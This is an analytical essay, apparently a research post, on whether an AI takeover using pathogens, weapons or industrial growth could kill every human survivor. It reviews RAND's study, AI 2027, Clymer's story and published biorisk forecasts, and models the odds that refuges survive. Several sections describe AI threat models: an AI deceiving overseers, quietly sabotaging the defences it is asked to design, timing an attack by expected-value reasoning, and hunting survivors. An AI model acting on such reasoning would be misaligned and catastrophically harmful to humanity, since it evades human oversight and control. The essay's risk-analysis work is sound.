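Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined these requirements in RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). They tested their hypothesis that nobody could describe a conclusive extinction threat from AI by working through how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate to kill everyone, and what would stop it. Vermeer explains in *Scientific American* that they considered only whether an AI could do this, not whether it would want to.

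RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and cold. The researchers couldn't determine whether a pathogen was a likely extinction risk, but they "cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

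The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail without any one of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

To hunt down survivors, an AI would have to operate without human maintainers. According to the passages in The Sociable, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. But the AI would still have to infect isolated communities, which is the key limitation in the team's pathogen scenario, or kill them in some other way. Vermeer also thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and an AI that stopped after killing 99.99% of humanity would leave many times that number alive.

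RAND's study and *AI 2027* disagree less than their tones suggest. *AI 2027* gives its AI, Consensus-1, all four capabilities on RAND's list, including the robots it needs to keep operating without people. RAND's study is good evidence that a pathogen alone would not be enough to kill everyone, and it usefully lists what else an AI would need, but it is much weaker evidence that no future AI could have those things. Vermeer himself writes that someone could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps without intending to.

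Vermeer and his colleagues also consider combined attacks. A pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if the attacker then used nuclear weapons against the remaining population centres. That would be a greater danger to a closed country with large towns than to scattered forest groups. They add that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so extinction could follow even if there were initially enough survivors for the population to recover.

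### An AI with plenty of time

Critics of the RAND study reply that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. They give the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. By their figures, it killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands then surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could kill the rest of humanity later, by any method and as slowly as it liked.

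The possibility that an AI could hunt down survivors is a good objection to any argument that relies on the difficulty of killing everyone quickly. If a hidden group faces the same chance *h* of discovery every year, its chance of staying hidden for *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. If *h* is 10%, a group has a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten years and a 0.5% chance for fifty. If there were 200 such groups, and the discovery of one didn't affect the others' chances, the chance that at least one was still hidden would be about 64% after fifty years but only about 0.5% after a hundred.

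The result is very different if a few groups are much harder to find than the others. If five of the 200 each face a 1% chance of discovery per year, the probability that at least one is still hidden is about 90% after a century and about 3% after five centuries. Survival therefore depends much more on how hard the last few groups are to find than on the average difficulty. Nobody knows the real chances, and they would change if the AI stopped searching or the groups grew and spread.

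Controlling a country also doesn't guarantee finding everyone in it. An estimated 28,000 Jews went into hiding in the Netherlands during the German occupation, and more than half of them survived, although the occupiers had police, informers and population records. But other people fed and sheltered them, and Allied armies ended the occupation after five years. People hiding from Consensus-1 would have no outside helpers and no army coming to free them.

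Waiting would also be harder on the survivors than on the AI. A submarine crew has to find food within months, or within about five years if the submarine is converted as Turchin and Green propose. People in a bunker eventually have to come out and farm. But uncontacted peoples and many islanders can feed themselves for as long as their forests and fishing grounds remain, so waiting alone would not force them out.

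The critics are therefore right that an AI in secure control would not need to kill everyone in its first attack. But extinction would then depend more on the AI's goals. It would have less to fear from a few hidden people, and it would need a reason to kill them that lasted for decades or centuries.

### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people could prevent the disease from reaching nearly everyone in the first place. He mainly objects that in *AI 2027* the leading AI gains enormous destructive power while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. In the scenario, most diseases have cures by 2029. He argues that if one AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

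He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four. Tests that immediately told people they were infected could cut it by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, together they would cut spread by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Measles, with an *R* of 12 to 18, would then infect at most one new person per case and could no longer cause a growing epidemic. Constant genetic sequencing of the air and surroundings would also make it hard for an unknown pathogen to spread undetected.

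These are rough guesses, and the factor of three depends on tests that can recognise a pathogen nobody has seen before. Buterin also admits that his arguments about biology don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones. He thinks neither could produce a sudden, complete victory and that people could more easily see how to defend against them. He says little about how a submarine crew or an island would defend itself against either.

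His argument doesn't require the defences to save everyone, though. A high probability that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a powerful position and could lose it. Let *w* be the value to the AI of a successful attack, *s* the value of leaving things as they are, and *v* the value of the situation after a failed attack. If *p* is the chance of success, attacking is worthwhile only if

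*p* > (*s* − *v*)/(*w* − *v*)

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to an AI and peace is worth 90. If a failed attack is worth 0, the AI should attack only if it is more than 90% sure of winning. If a failed attack is worth 80, that threshold falls to 50%.

Deterrence therefore depends on what the survivors could do. A few hundred million people with working armies, or a rival AI, might destroy much of what the attacker had. A thousand people at Antarctic stations could do almost nothing to the attacker. Their survival would prevent extinction, at least for a time, but the AI might not consider that a failure. Missile submarine crews probably have the most deterrent value, since their job is already to retaliate after an attack on their country.

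Consensus-1, the AI in the AI Futures Project's scenario, behaves as this reasoning predicts. It waits unusually long before turning on people because each delay gives it more power and a better chance of success. By 2030, everyone knows it could overpower them, so little is left to deter it.

Buterin lists three conditions for his defences to work. Local authorities must run physical security, including defence against drones, and must not all be controlled by the leading AI. That AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences by hacking. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. In *AI 2027*, the first and third conditions fail before the attack starts.

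### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo, who expects events to be messier than the scenario, agrees that longer timelines would leave more room for defences, and that a company with a trustworthy superintelligence could foil any particular plan, including a biological one, by preparing well enough. But the race ending has no trustworthy superintelligence, because humanity never learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone. The AIs that plan the attack would also design the filters, vaccines and sensors, and would sabotage the ones that mattered.

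In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski wrote that if a particular defence would block a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. He also thought a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan humans can describe. Tom Davidson replied that such sabotage might be visible, because the company could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas for defence and compare them with the AI's list. If the AI had missed a very good one, that would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it not to.

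Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on such evidence. He thought the AI could fund many impressive projects and leave out only those that would stop it, and the staff would disagree about whether the gaps showed bad intent or bad judgement. He compared the staff to members of the public who worry about OpenAI's power but can't agree on what the company should do. Lukas Finnveden objected that a company has much more power over its own AI than a few worried citizens have over a company. Kokotajlo conceded that it would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences built.

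They also disagreed about how much a lead of a few months would matter. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AIs six months behind would lose. Davidson thought they might not, because installing equipment across the world takes years, whichever AI designed it. Finnveden added that several untrustworthy AIs might cooperate against people and divide the gains, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*.

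Kokotajlo has the better argument under the scenario's assumptions, because Buterin's defences require at least one strong and trustworthy AI, or a human government that the leading AI hasn't captured. Buterin's case is much stronger in a world with several competing AIs and a slower build-up, where a government might detect and stop an attack long before the only survivors were on submarines and islands.

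Some isolated people would also be harder to sabotage than a modern city. An uncontacted group in the Amazon uses no AI-designed equipment, and a house filter made before the AIs took over can't contain a flaw they put there. This would help such people survive the pathogens but would not protect them from machines that came afterwards.

### When the habitat goes

An AI could also kill survivors without looking for them or knowing they existed. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues that an AI with total power and no reason to keep people alive would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial growth. For example, it might overheat the oceans or use up living things for energy and materials.

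Rapid growth could do this in about a decade. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach a tenth of that sunlight, 12,000 terawatts, in a little over nine years. If the energy came from nuclear power or from collectors in space, the planet would have to radiate about a tenth more heat than it does now, and the surface would probably warm by more than 10°C. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat but cover land that people need for food.

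In *AI 2027*, the AI has rebuilt the Earth's surface by 2035, five years after the attack. A bunker stocked for five years, the longest period that Radius Engineering advertised, would run out of food about then, and the people inside would come out among data centres and laboratories. Uncontacted peoples and islanders would have enough food at first, but would starve once the forest or the fish disappeared, even if they stayed hidden.

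RAND's study provides some independent support for this danger. RAND's researchers considered the deliberate release of extremely powerful greenhouse gases the clearest potential exception to their hypothesis, because it could leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. Such a plan would not require anyone to find the survivors, though the researchers were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

An AI wouldn't have to destroy the Earth to grow, though. The AI Futures Project notes in a footnote to its ending that if Earth were special to the AI, it could preserve the planet and get materials from Mercury and the asteroids. The danger to a hidden group therefore depends on how fast the AI wants to expand and whether it cares at all about what it destroys.

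### Would an AI need every survivor dead?

Redwood Research's notes suggest that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Even with a delay that long, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* also guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI's development by more like a month than a year.

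If that is right, an AI that cared about people only very slightly might let them live. Greenblatt gives several reasons it might not. It could be too impatient to accept any delay, or several AIs could be racing one another and unable to agree to slow down. It could also neglect a small wish to keep people alive, as people often neglect things that matter little to them.

A slight preference for keeping people alive would also protect them less during the takeover, when killing them might improve the AI's chance of winning. An isolated group that escaped the pathogens might therefore be in most danger while the AI still had enemies. After that, the AI would be less likely to kill the group deliberately, but the group would still need somewhere to live.

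In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks an AI is unlikely to kill billions and then leave the rest alone. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the disadvantages of its actions as carefully as Greenblatt supposes, because current systems that defy people are often behaving irrationally when they do.

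Levin's argument about resistance is convincing for a closed country with an army and for nuclear-armed submarines. It is much less convincing for the Sentinelese or the people of Tristan da Cunha, who could not threaten a robot economy and might not know it existed. An AI that killed only dangerous survivors could therefore spare the communities best able to live without the outside world. An irrational AI might kill them anyway, but it also might not search thoroughly.

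*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a story by the AI safety researcher Clymer, describes an AI that decides to keep the survivors alive. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare rather than a prediction. The AI, U3, uses engineered pathogens, but they would not reach nuclear submarines or pilots whom the military had moved into makeshift shelters. These forces could destroy U3's industry while it was still small, and U3 fights the remaining armies for months.

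By early 2027 in the story, about 250 million people, 3% of the world's population, are alive. Many have found ways to filter their air, but they are starving. U3 still needs people, so human recruits work in its factories and collect survivors from their hiding places. Robots don't outnumber human workers until 2031. U3 could then kill the remaining people, but it still has "a grain of morality" and builds glass domes for them instead.

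| | *AI 2027* | Clymer's story |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI need human workers when it attacks? | no | yes |
| Survivors of the pathogens | a few, in places such as bunkers and submarines | about 3% of the population |
| What happens to them | drones kill them | U3's forces gather them, and U3 later houses them in domes |
| Outcome for humanity | extinction | survival without power |

In Clymer's story, domes protect people from a contaminated biosphere and rising heat. Anyone who stayed hidden outside would probably have died, so people survive because the AI finds them. The story is fiction and provides no evidence about what an AI would do, but it illustrates how an AI could have both the means to kill every survivor and a reason, however slight, not to.

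The two stories also differ in whether the AI still needs people when it attacks. U3 attacks before it has enough robots, so it has to keep some people alive for years, while Consensus-1 waits until it needs nobody. An AI that felt threatened by rivals might have to act early, as U3 does, and would then have much less capacity to pursue survivors in remote places.

### What AI and robots can do in 2026

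Current AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do that, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so some of these limits may be weakening.

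Biology raises more concern. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models already make biological weapons more likely. They think safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that people need practical knowledge a model can't give them. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report from August 2026 treats such weapons as potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists, health agencies and technology companies develop suitable safeguards. These warnings are mainly about people who use AI to make a weapon, and those people would have the usual difficulty reaching survivors afterwards.

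Robots are much further from what the follow-up killing would require. Factories worldwide installed a little over half a million industrial robots in 2024, most of them fixed arms. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the world is making 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028, more than twenty times as many, and they can build and repair one another. Today, AI still depends on people to mine metal, run power stations and replace broken parts. If a pathogen killed nearly everyone now, the data centres would probably stop working while many of the isolated survivors still had food.

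## How likely do analysts think extinction is once survivors are counted?

Published estimates of the chance that disease will end humanity in the next century or so range from about two in a million to one in thirty. Analysts count different outcomes as the end of humanity, and most don't explain how they accounted for people on islands, in bunkers or at sea.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

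From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people predicted global disasters and tried to change one another's minds. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The other 80 were experts, 14 of them on biological risks. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports these median forecasts:

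| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| An engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| A natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The threshold of 5,000 is close to the number of people whom isolation might save. A pandemic that left only 2,000 submariners and Antarctic staff would count as extinction in the tournament, but one that spared most of the world's uncontacted peoples, perhaps 10,000 people, would not. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance that fewer than 5,000 people will be left by 2100 must therefore think the chance that everyone will be dead by then is 1% or less. But the forecast doesn't cover a group of 6,000 survivors that dies out in the following century.

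We can't tell how much thought the forecasters gave to survivors, because they gave no reasons for their answers. The organisers feared that written arguments about extinction might contain dangerous information, so they kept the extinction questions out of the main tournament and asked them in surveys before and after it. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median estimate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%. The biological risk experts' median rose slightly, but only seven of the 14 completed the second survey.

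The experts' other answers don't fit easily with a 1% chance of extinction. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for attacks by governments and for attacks by other groups. The questions cover different periods, which may explain part of the mismatch. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their answers, or may have had in mind something the other questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. In the second case, their 1% would include attacks like the one in *AI 2027*.

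These experts probably also worry about extinction more than most of their colleagues. The organisers recruited some of them through groups that study existential risk, and said in a reply under Williams's post that they would expect less concern from people at an ordinary conference on global health security.

### The chance of extinction per pandemic

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the tournament's forecasts to examine whether faster scientific progress might do more harm than good. He estimates that an engineered pandemic that has killed more than 1% of people has a 0.2% chance of going on to cause extinction, based on the superforecasters' medians, or 3.9%, based on the experts'.

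For the experts, he starts with their 1% chance of extinction by 2100. From other forecasts in the tournament, mainly those of its AI experts, he estimates a 30.1% chance that AI will have transformed the world by then or that something else will have ended it, and he assumes that no engineered pandemic could happen afterwards. The chance of extinction in a world that still resembles ours is therefore 1%/0.699, or 1.43%. He also assumes that nobody will be able to engineer an extinction before about 2037. Spread over the 63 years from then to 2100, 1.43% comes to 0.0229% a year. From the forecasts for 2030 and 2050, he estimates that the chance of an engineered pandemic will be 0.58% a year in the same period. Dividing 0.0229 by 0.58 gives 3.9%. (His text also gives the second rate as 0.53%, which would make the answer 4.3%.)

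A simpler check is to divide the tournament's medians directly. For superforecasters, 0.01% divided by 4% is 0.25%, close to Clancy's figure. For experts, 1% divided by 10.25% is 9.8%, two and a half times his. The results for experts differ because they expected the risk of a pandemic to fall after 2050, whereas Clancy keeps it at 0.58% a year until 2100. His rate implies a 31% chance of a pandemic between 2037 and 2100, about twice what the experts' own forecast allows. He chose a steady rate partly to avoid making science look too safe, but it also lowers the estimated chance that each pandemic ends in extinction. The 9.8% figure is therefore closer to the experts' view, although no expert gave it.

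The experts' medians also imply that about one in three pandemics that killed at least a tenth of humanity would go on to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Clancy reprints the median for catastrophes as 4% instead of 3%, which would make it one in four. The superforecasters' medians imply about one in 80. The experts' ratio seems too high for a disease that spreads by itself, because a catastrophe could mean anything from 830 million deaths to more than eight billion. The ratio is easier to defend if most of the engineered pandemics they imagined were attempts to kill everyone.

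### Three models from 2017

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction from biological weapons so that they could compare spending on extreme threats with spending on ordinary ones. They described their results as rough guesses at the order of magnitude. Each of their three models uses a single judgement instead of any analysis of the last survivors.

Their first model is an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median participant gave an engineered pandemic a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. This estimate is entirely a judgement, and it doesn't show how the participants' views about isolated people affected it.

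The second model starts from an estimate in a US government-commissioned assessment of research on dangerous pathogens. The estimated chance that an accident in American research would start a global pandemic was between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Finally, they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, which gives a chance of between 1.6 and 80 in a million per century.

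The paper's figure of one in 10,000 is meant to be very cautious, and the paper calls it "somewhat arbitrary". The figure also includes cases in which civilisation collapses for good, although the paper elsewhere defines existential risk as total extinction. The number for extinction alone would be lower, but the paper doesn't provide a way to calculate it.

The third model extrapolates from past violence. Earlier researchers found that the death tolls of terrorist attacks and wars roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of an event falls by the same factor each time the death toll rises tenfold. For chemical and biological terrorism, that factor is about three, and the share of attacks that kill more than *x* people is *x*^(−0.5), so a share of 0.000014 would kill more than 5 billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and supposed that 10% of attacks that large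 would eventually lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society. This gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

The power law implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Under the model's assumptions, a new war starts every two years, biological weapons are responsible in 10% of the most extreme cases, and extinction follows in 10% of those. The annual risk of extinction is then 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5 in a million.

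A power law doesn't account for how much harder it is to reach people on Pitcairn than people in a city. If the curve for terrorism continued to 8.3 billion deaths, an attack that killed everyone would be 78% as likely as one that killed more than 5 billion. The 10% step corrects for this, but it still looks high. Five billion deaths would leave 3.3 billion people today, and Rodriguez thought extinction fairly unlikely even with 800,000 survivors. But the model may greatly underestimate how often such attacks will happen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that their historical figures leave out the main source of future danger, technology that makes biological weapons much easier to build.

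Snyder-Beattie has since become more doubtful that disease alone could kill everyone, and in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* he writes that he now considers this unlikely even in exotic cases. He thinks it might require a pathogen that spreads to people extensively from the environment, because otherwise some people could survive by keeping their distance from others. He believes most of the existential risk comes from indirect routes, such as a disease that kills too many people for anyone to rebuild industrial civilisation, or an AI that uses biological weapons in a takeover. The first could leave millions alive, while the fate of any survivors in the second would depend on the AI.

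### Ord's one in thirty

The best-known high estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 from natural ones. The one in 30 is not an estimate of extinction alone, because an existential catastrophe can also be a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which many people might survive. Ord wrote that for natural pandemics, most of the remaining risk came from a permanent collapse of civilisation.

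Surveys about AI can be just as ambiguous. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or an equally bad outcome.

Williams compares Ord's estimate with several others. The figures for the Oxford survey and the tournament add natural and engineered pathogens together.

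| Estimate | Probability | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 3.3% by 2120 | existential catastrophe |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | 2.05% by 2100 | extinction |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 1.01% by 2100 | fewer than 5,000 people left |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, 2021 | 0.17% by 2100 | population falls by more than 95% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.012% by 2100 | fewer than 5,000 people left |
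| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0.01% by 2115 | "infinite impact" |

The Oxford survey is also the first model in the 2017 paper, so the two should count as one estimate. Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement among the estimates. A 95% fall in population would leave about 415 million people, so it should be more likely than a fall to below 5,000. Yet the Metaculus forecasters gave the 95% fall a sixth of the probability that the tournament experts gave the fall to below 5,000. The two groups evidently disagree about how dangerous pathogens are, whether or not they also disagree about survivors' chances.

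### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, examined the arguments in Ord's chapter and concluded that they don't support a figure anywhere near one in 30. He accepts many of Ord's facts, such as that laboratories have had dangerous leaks, that biotechnology is becoming cheaper, and that the Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme. But he thinks they fall far short of explaining how a pathogen could cause an existential catastrophe. For example, the assessment of pathogen research that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used modelled at most 80 million deaths. Thorstad also cites an expert who doubted that the Soviet programme had produced a weapon that could change the outcome of even one battle. He complains that he has had trouble getting people who give high estimates to tell him what the threat is supposed to be.

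The hardest thing to explain would be how the disease reaches the last few thousand people. A laboratory leak or a secret weapons programme could explain how a terrible pandemic started, but not how the infection would get into an Antarctic station that had closed to arrivals for the winter before the release.

Thorstad wrote in his post that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes answered in the comments that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which might kill more than half or even 90% of those infected. He added that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023, and that nobody can have direct evidence about it yet. Vasco Grilo replied that vaccines and protective equipment would improve as well, and still found Ord's figure ad hoc.

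Other readers challenged Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate. One found that the evidence in the earlier post Thorstad relied on came from two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four. Another pointed out that Thorstad had cited the superforecasters' drop to 0.01% but not the experts' rise to 1%. Ord's figure is less than four times that 1%.

Jeff Kaufman came closest to describing a mechanism. Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology, had argued that an attack by one person would never be more than a regional incident. Kaufman answered that a contagious disease could start small and infect almost the whole world, either too fast to stop or so quietly that people noticed only much later. That answers Laas well, but infecting almost everyone is not enough for extinction, and Kaufman doesn't explain what would happen to the people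 who escaped infection.

Thorstad is right that Ord's published arguments don't justify his estimate of one in 30. But a poorly supported estimate can still be correct, and the failures of a Soviet programme are weak evidence about technology a century later, as Thorstad's critics point out. Neither side tried to estimate how many people a pandemic couldn't reach.

*People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* gives survivors a much larger role. It argues that biological disasters are extremely unlikely to cause total extinction or a permanent collapse, so people who want to prevent extinction should give more attention to other dangers, such as AI. This conclusion is reasonable if nobody attacks the survivors after the disease spreads. It is less convincing if an AI might use the disease and then pursue the people in the bunkers, because the biological and AI dangers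 would then be parts of the same attack.

### Many refuges with one weakness

The earlier calculation for 200 isolated communities, in its general form, shows how much survivors could change these estimates. If *k* refuges each have a probability *p* of surviving, whatever happens to the others, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 100 refuges each had an independent 5% chance of surviving, 95 would fail on average, but the chance that at least one survived would be 99.4%.

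Now suppose all 100 refuges use the same kind of air filter, which stops the pathogen in only 5% of possible attacks. Each refuge still has a 5% chance of surviving. But they all survive or fail together, so the chance that anyone is left is also 5%. An analyst who knew only the odds for a single refuge could not tell these two situations apart.

Real refuges would probably share some weaknesses but not all. Let *c* be the probability of a common-cause failure that defeats every refuge. The chance that at least one survives is then

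(1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If *c* is 30%, the 99.4% falls to 69.6%. The table keeps each refuge's own chance at 5%.

| Number of refuges | No common cause | 20% chance of common-cause failure | 30% chance of common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| 50 | 92% | 74% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 79.5% | 69.6% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 80% | 70% |

The chance of survival can't exceed 1 − *c*, however many refuges there are. When *c* is 30%, going from 100 refuges to 1,000 adds less than half a percentage point, while reducing *c* to 20% adds about ten points. Fifty refuges with a shared risk of 20% have a better chance than 1,000 with a shared risk of 30%. Adding refuges helps more when there are few of them, and going from ten to 50 more than doubles the chance of survival in every column.

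Having different kinds of refuge also raises the chance that someone survives. Suppose 50 of the refuges are filtered shelters and 50 are remote islands, and each kind has a separate 30% chance of a flaw that defeats all 50. Each kind then has a 64.6% chance of leaving at least one survivor, and the chance that at least one kind does so is 87.5%. The groups that might survive a pandemic have different weaknesses. A long silent period could let the pathogen reach every recently visited island but not a crew that sailed before the release, while the crew would run out of food long before the islanders.

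The same model can turn the tournament's forecasts into rough estimates of complete extinction. Suppose that every pandemic covered by the experts' 1% forecast is so lethal that only people in refuges could survive. With 100 refuges and a 30% chance of common-cause failure, no refuge would survive about 30% of these pandemics, so the chance that everyone dies by 2100 would be about 0.3%. Without common-cause failure, it would be about 0.006%. These estimates depend on invented values for *p*, *k* and *c*, but changing only the assumption about shared weaknesses can change the answer fiftyfold. The estimates also count humanity as surviving if a single refuge of 50 people does, although such a group might well die out later.

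A deliberate pursuer is a particularly serious common cause of failure because it can defeat refuges that have nothing else in common. Distance protects an island from infection, a sealed door protects a bunker, and hostility to strangers protects the Sentinelese. None of these gives much protection against an attacker that has armed machines and knows where the people are. Unlike a disease, a pursuer can try harder after a failed attempt and use what it learns from one refuge against the others, so the refuges' chances of survival are no longer independent.

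If the pursuer were less thorough and left each refuge a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving instead of none, the overall chance of survival would rise only from 69.6% to 72.4% with 100 refuges, but from 70% to 89% with 1,000. Having many refuges therefore helps against a pursuer that makes independent mistakes, but not against one that makes almost none.

Nobody has measured *c*, and the 30% is only an example. If RAND's researchers are right that an AI must first be able to operate without human maintainers, pursuit by an AI adds very little to *c* today. It would add more as robots took over running power stations and repairing machines, even if the number of refuges and the quality of their filters stayed the same.
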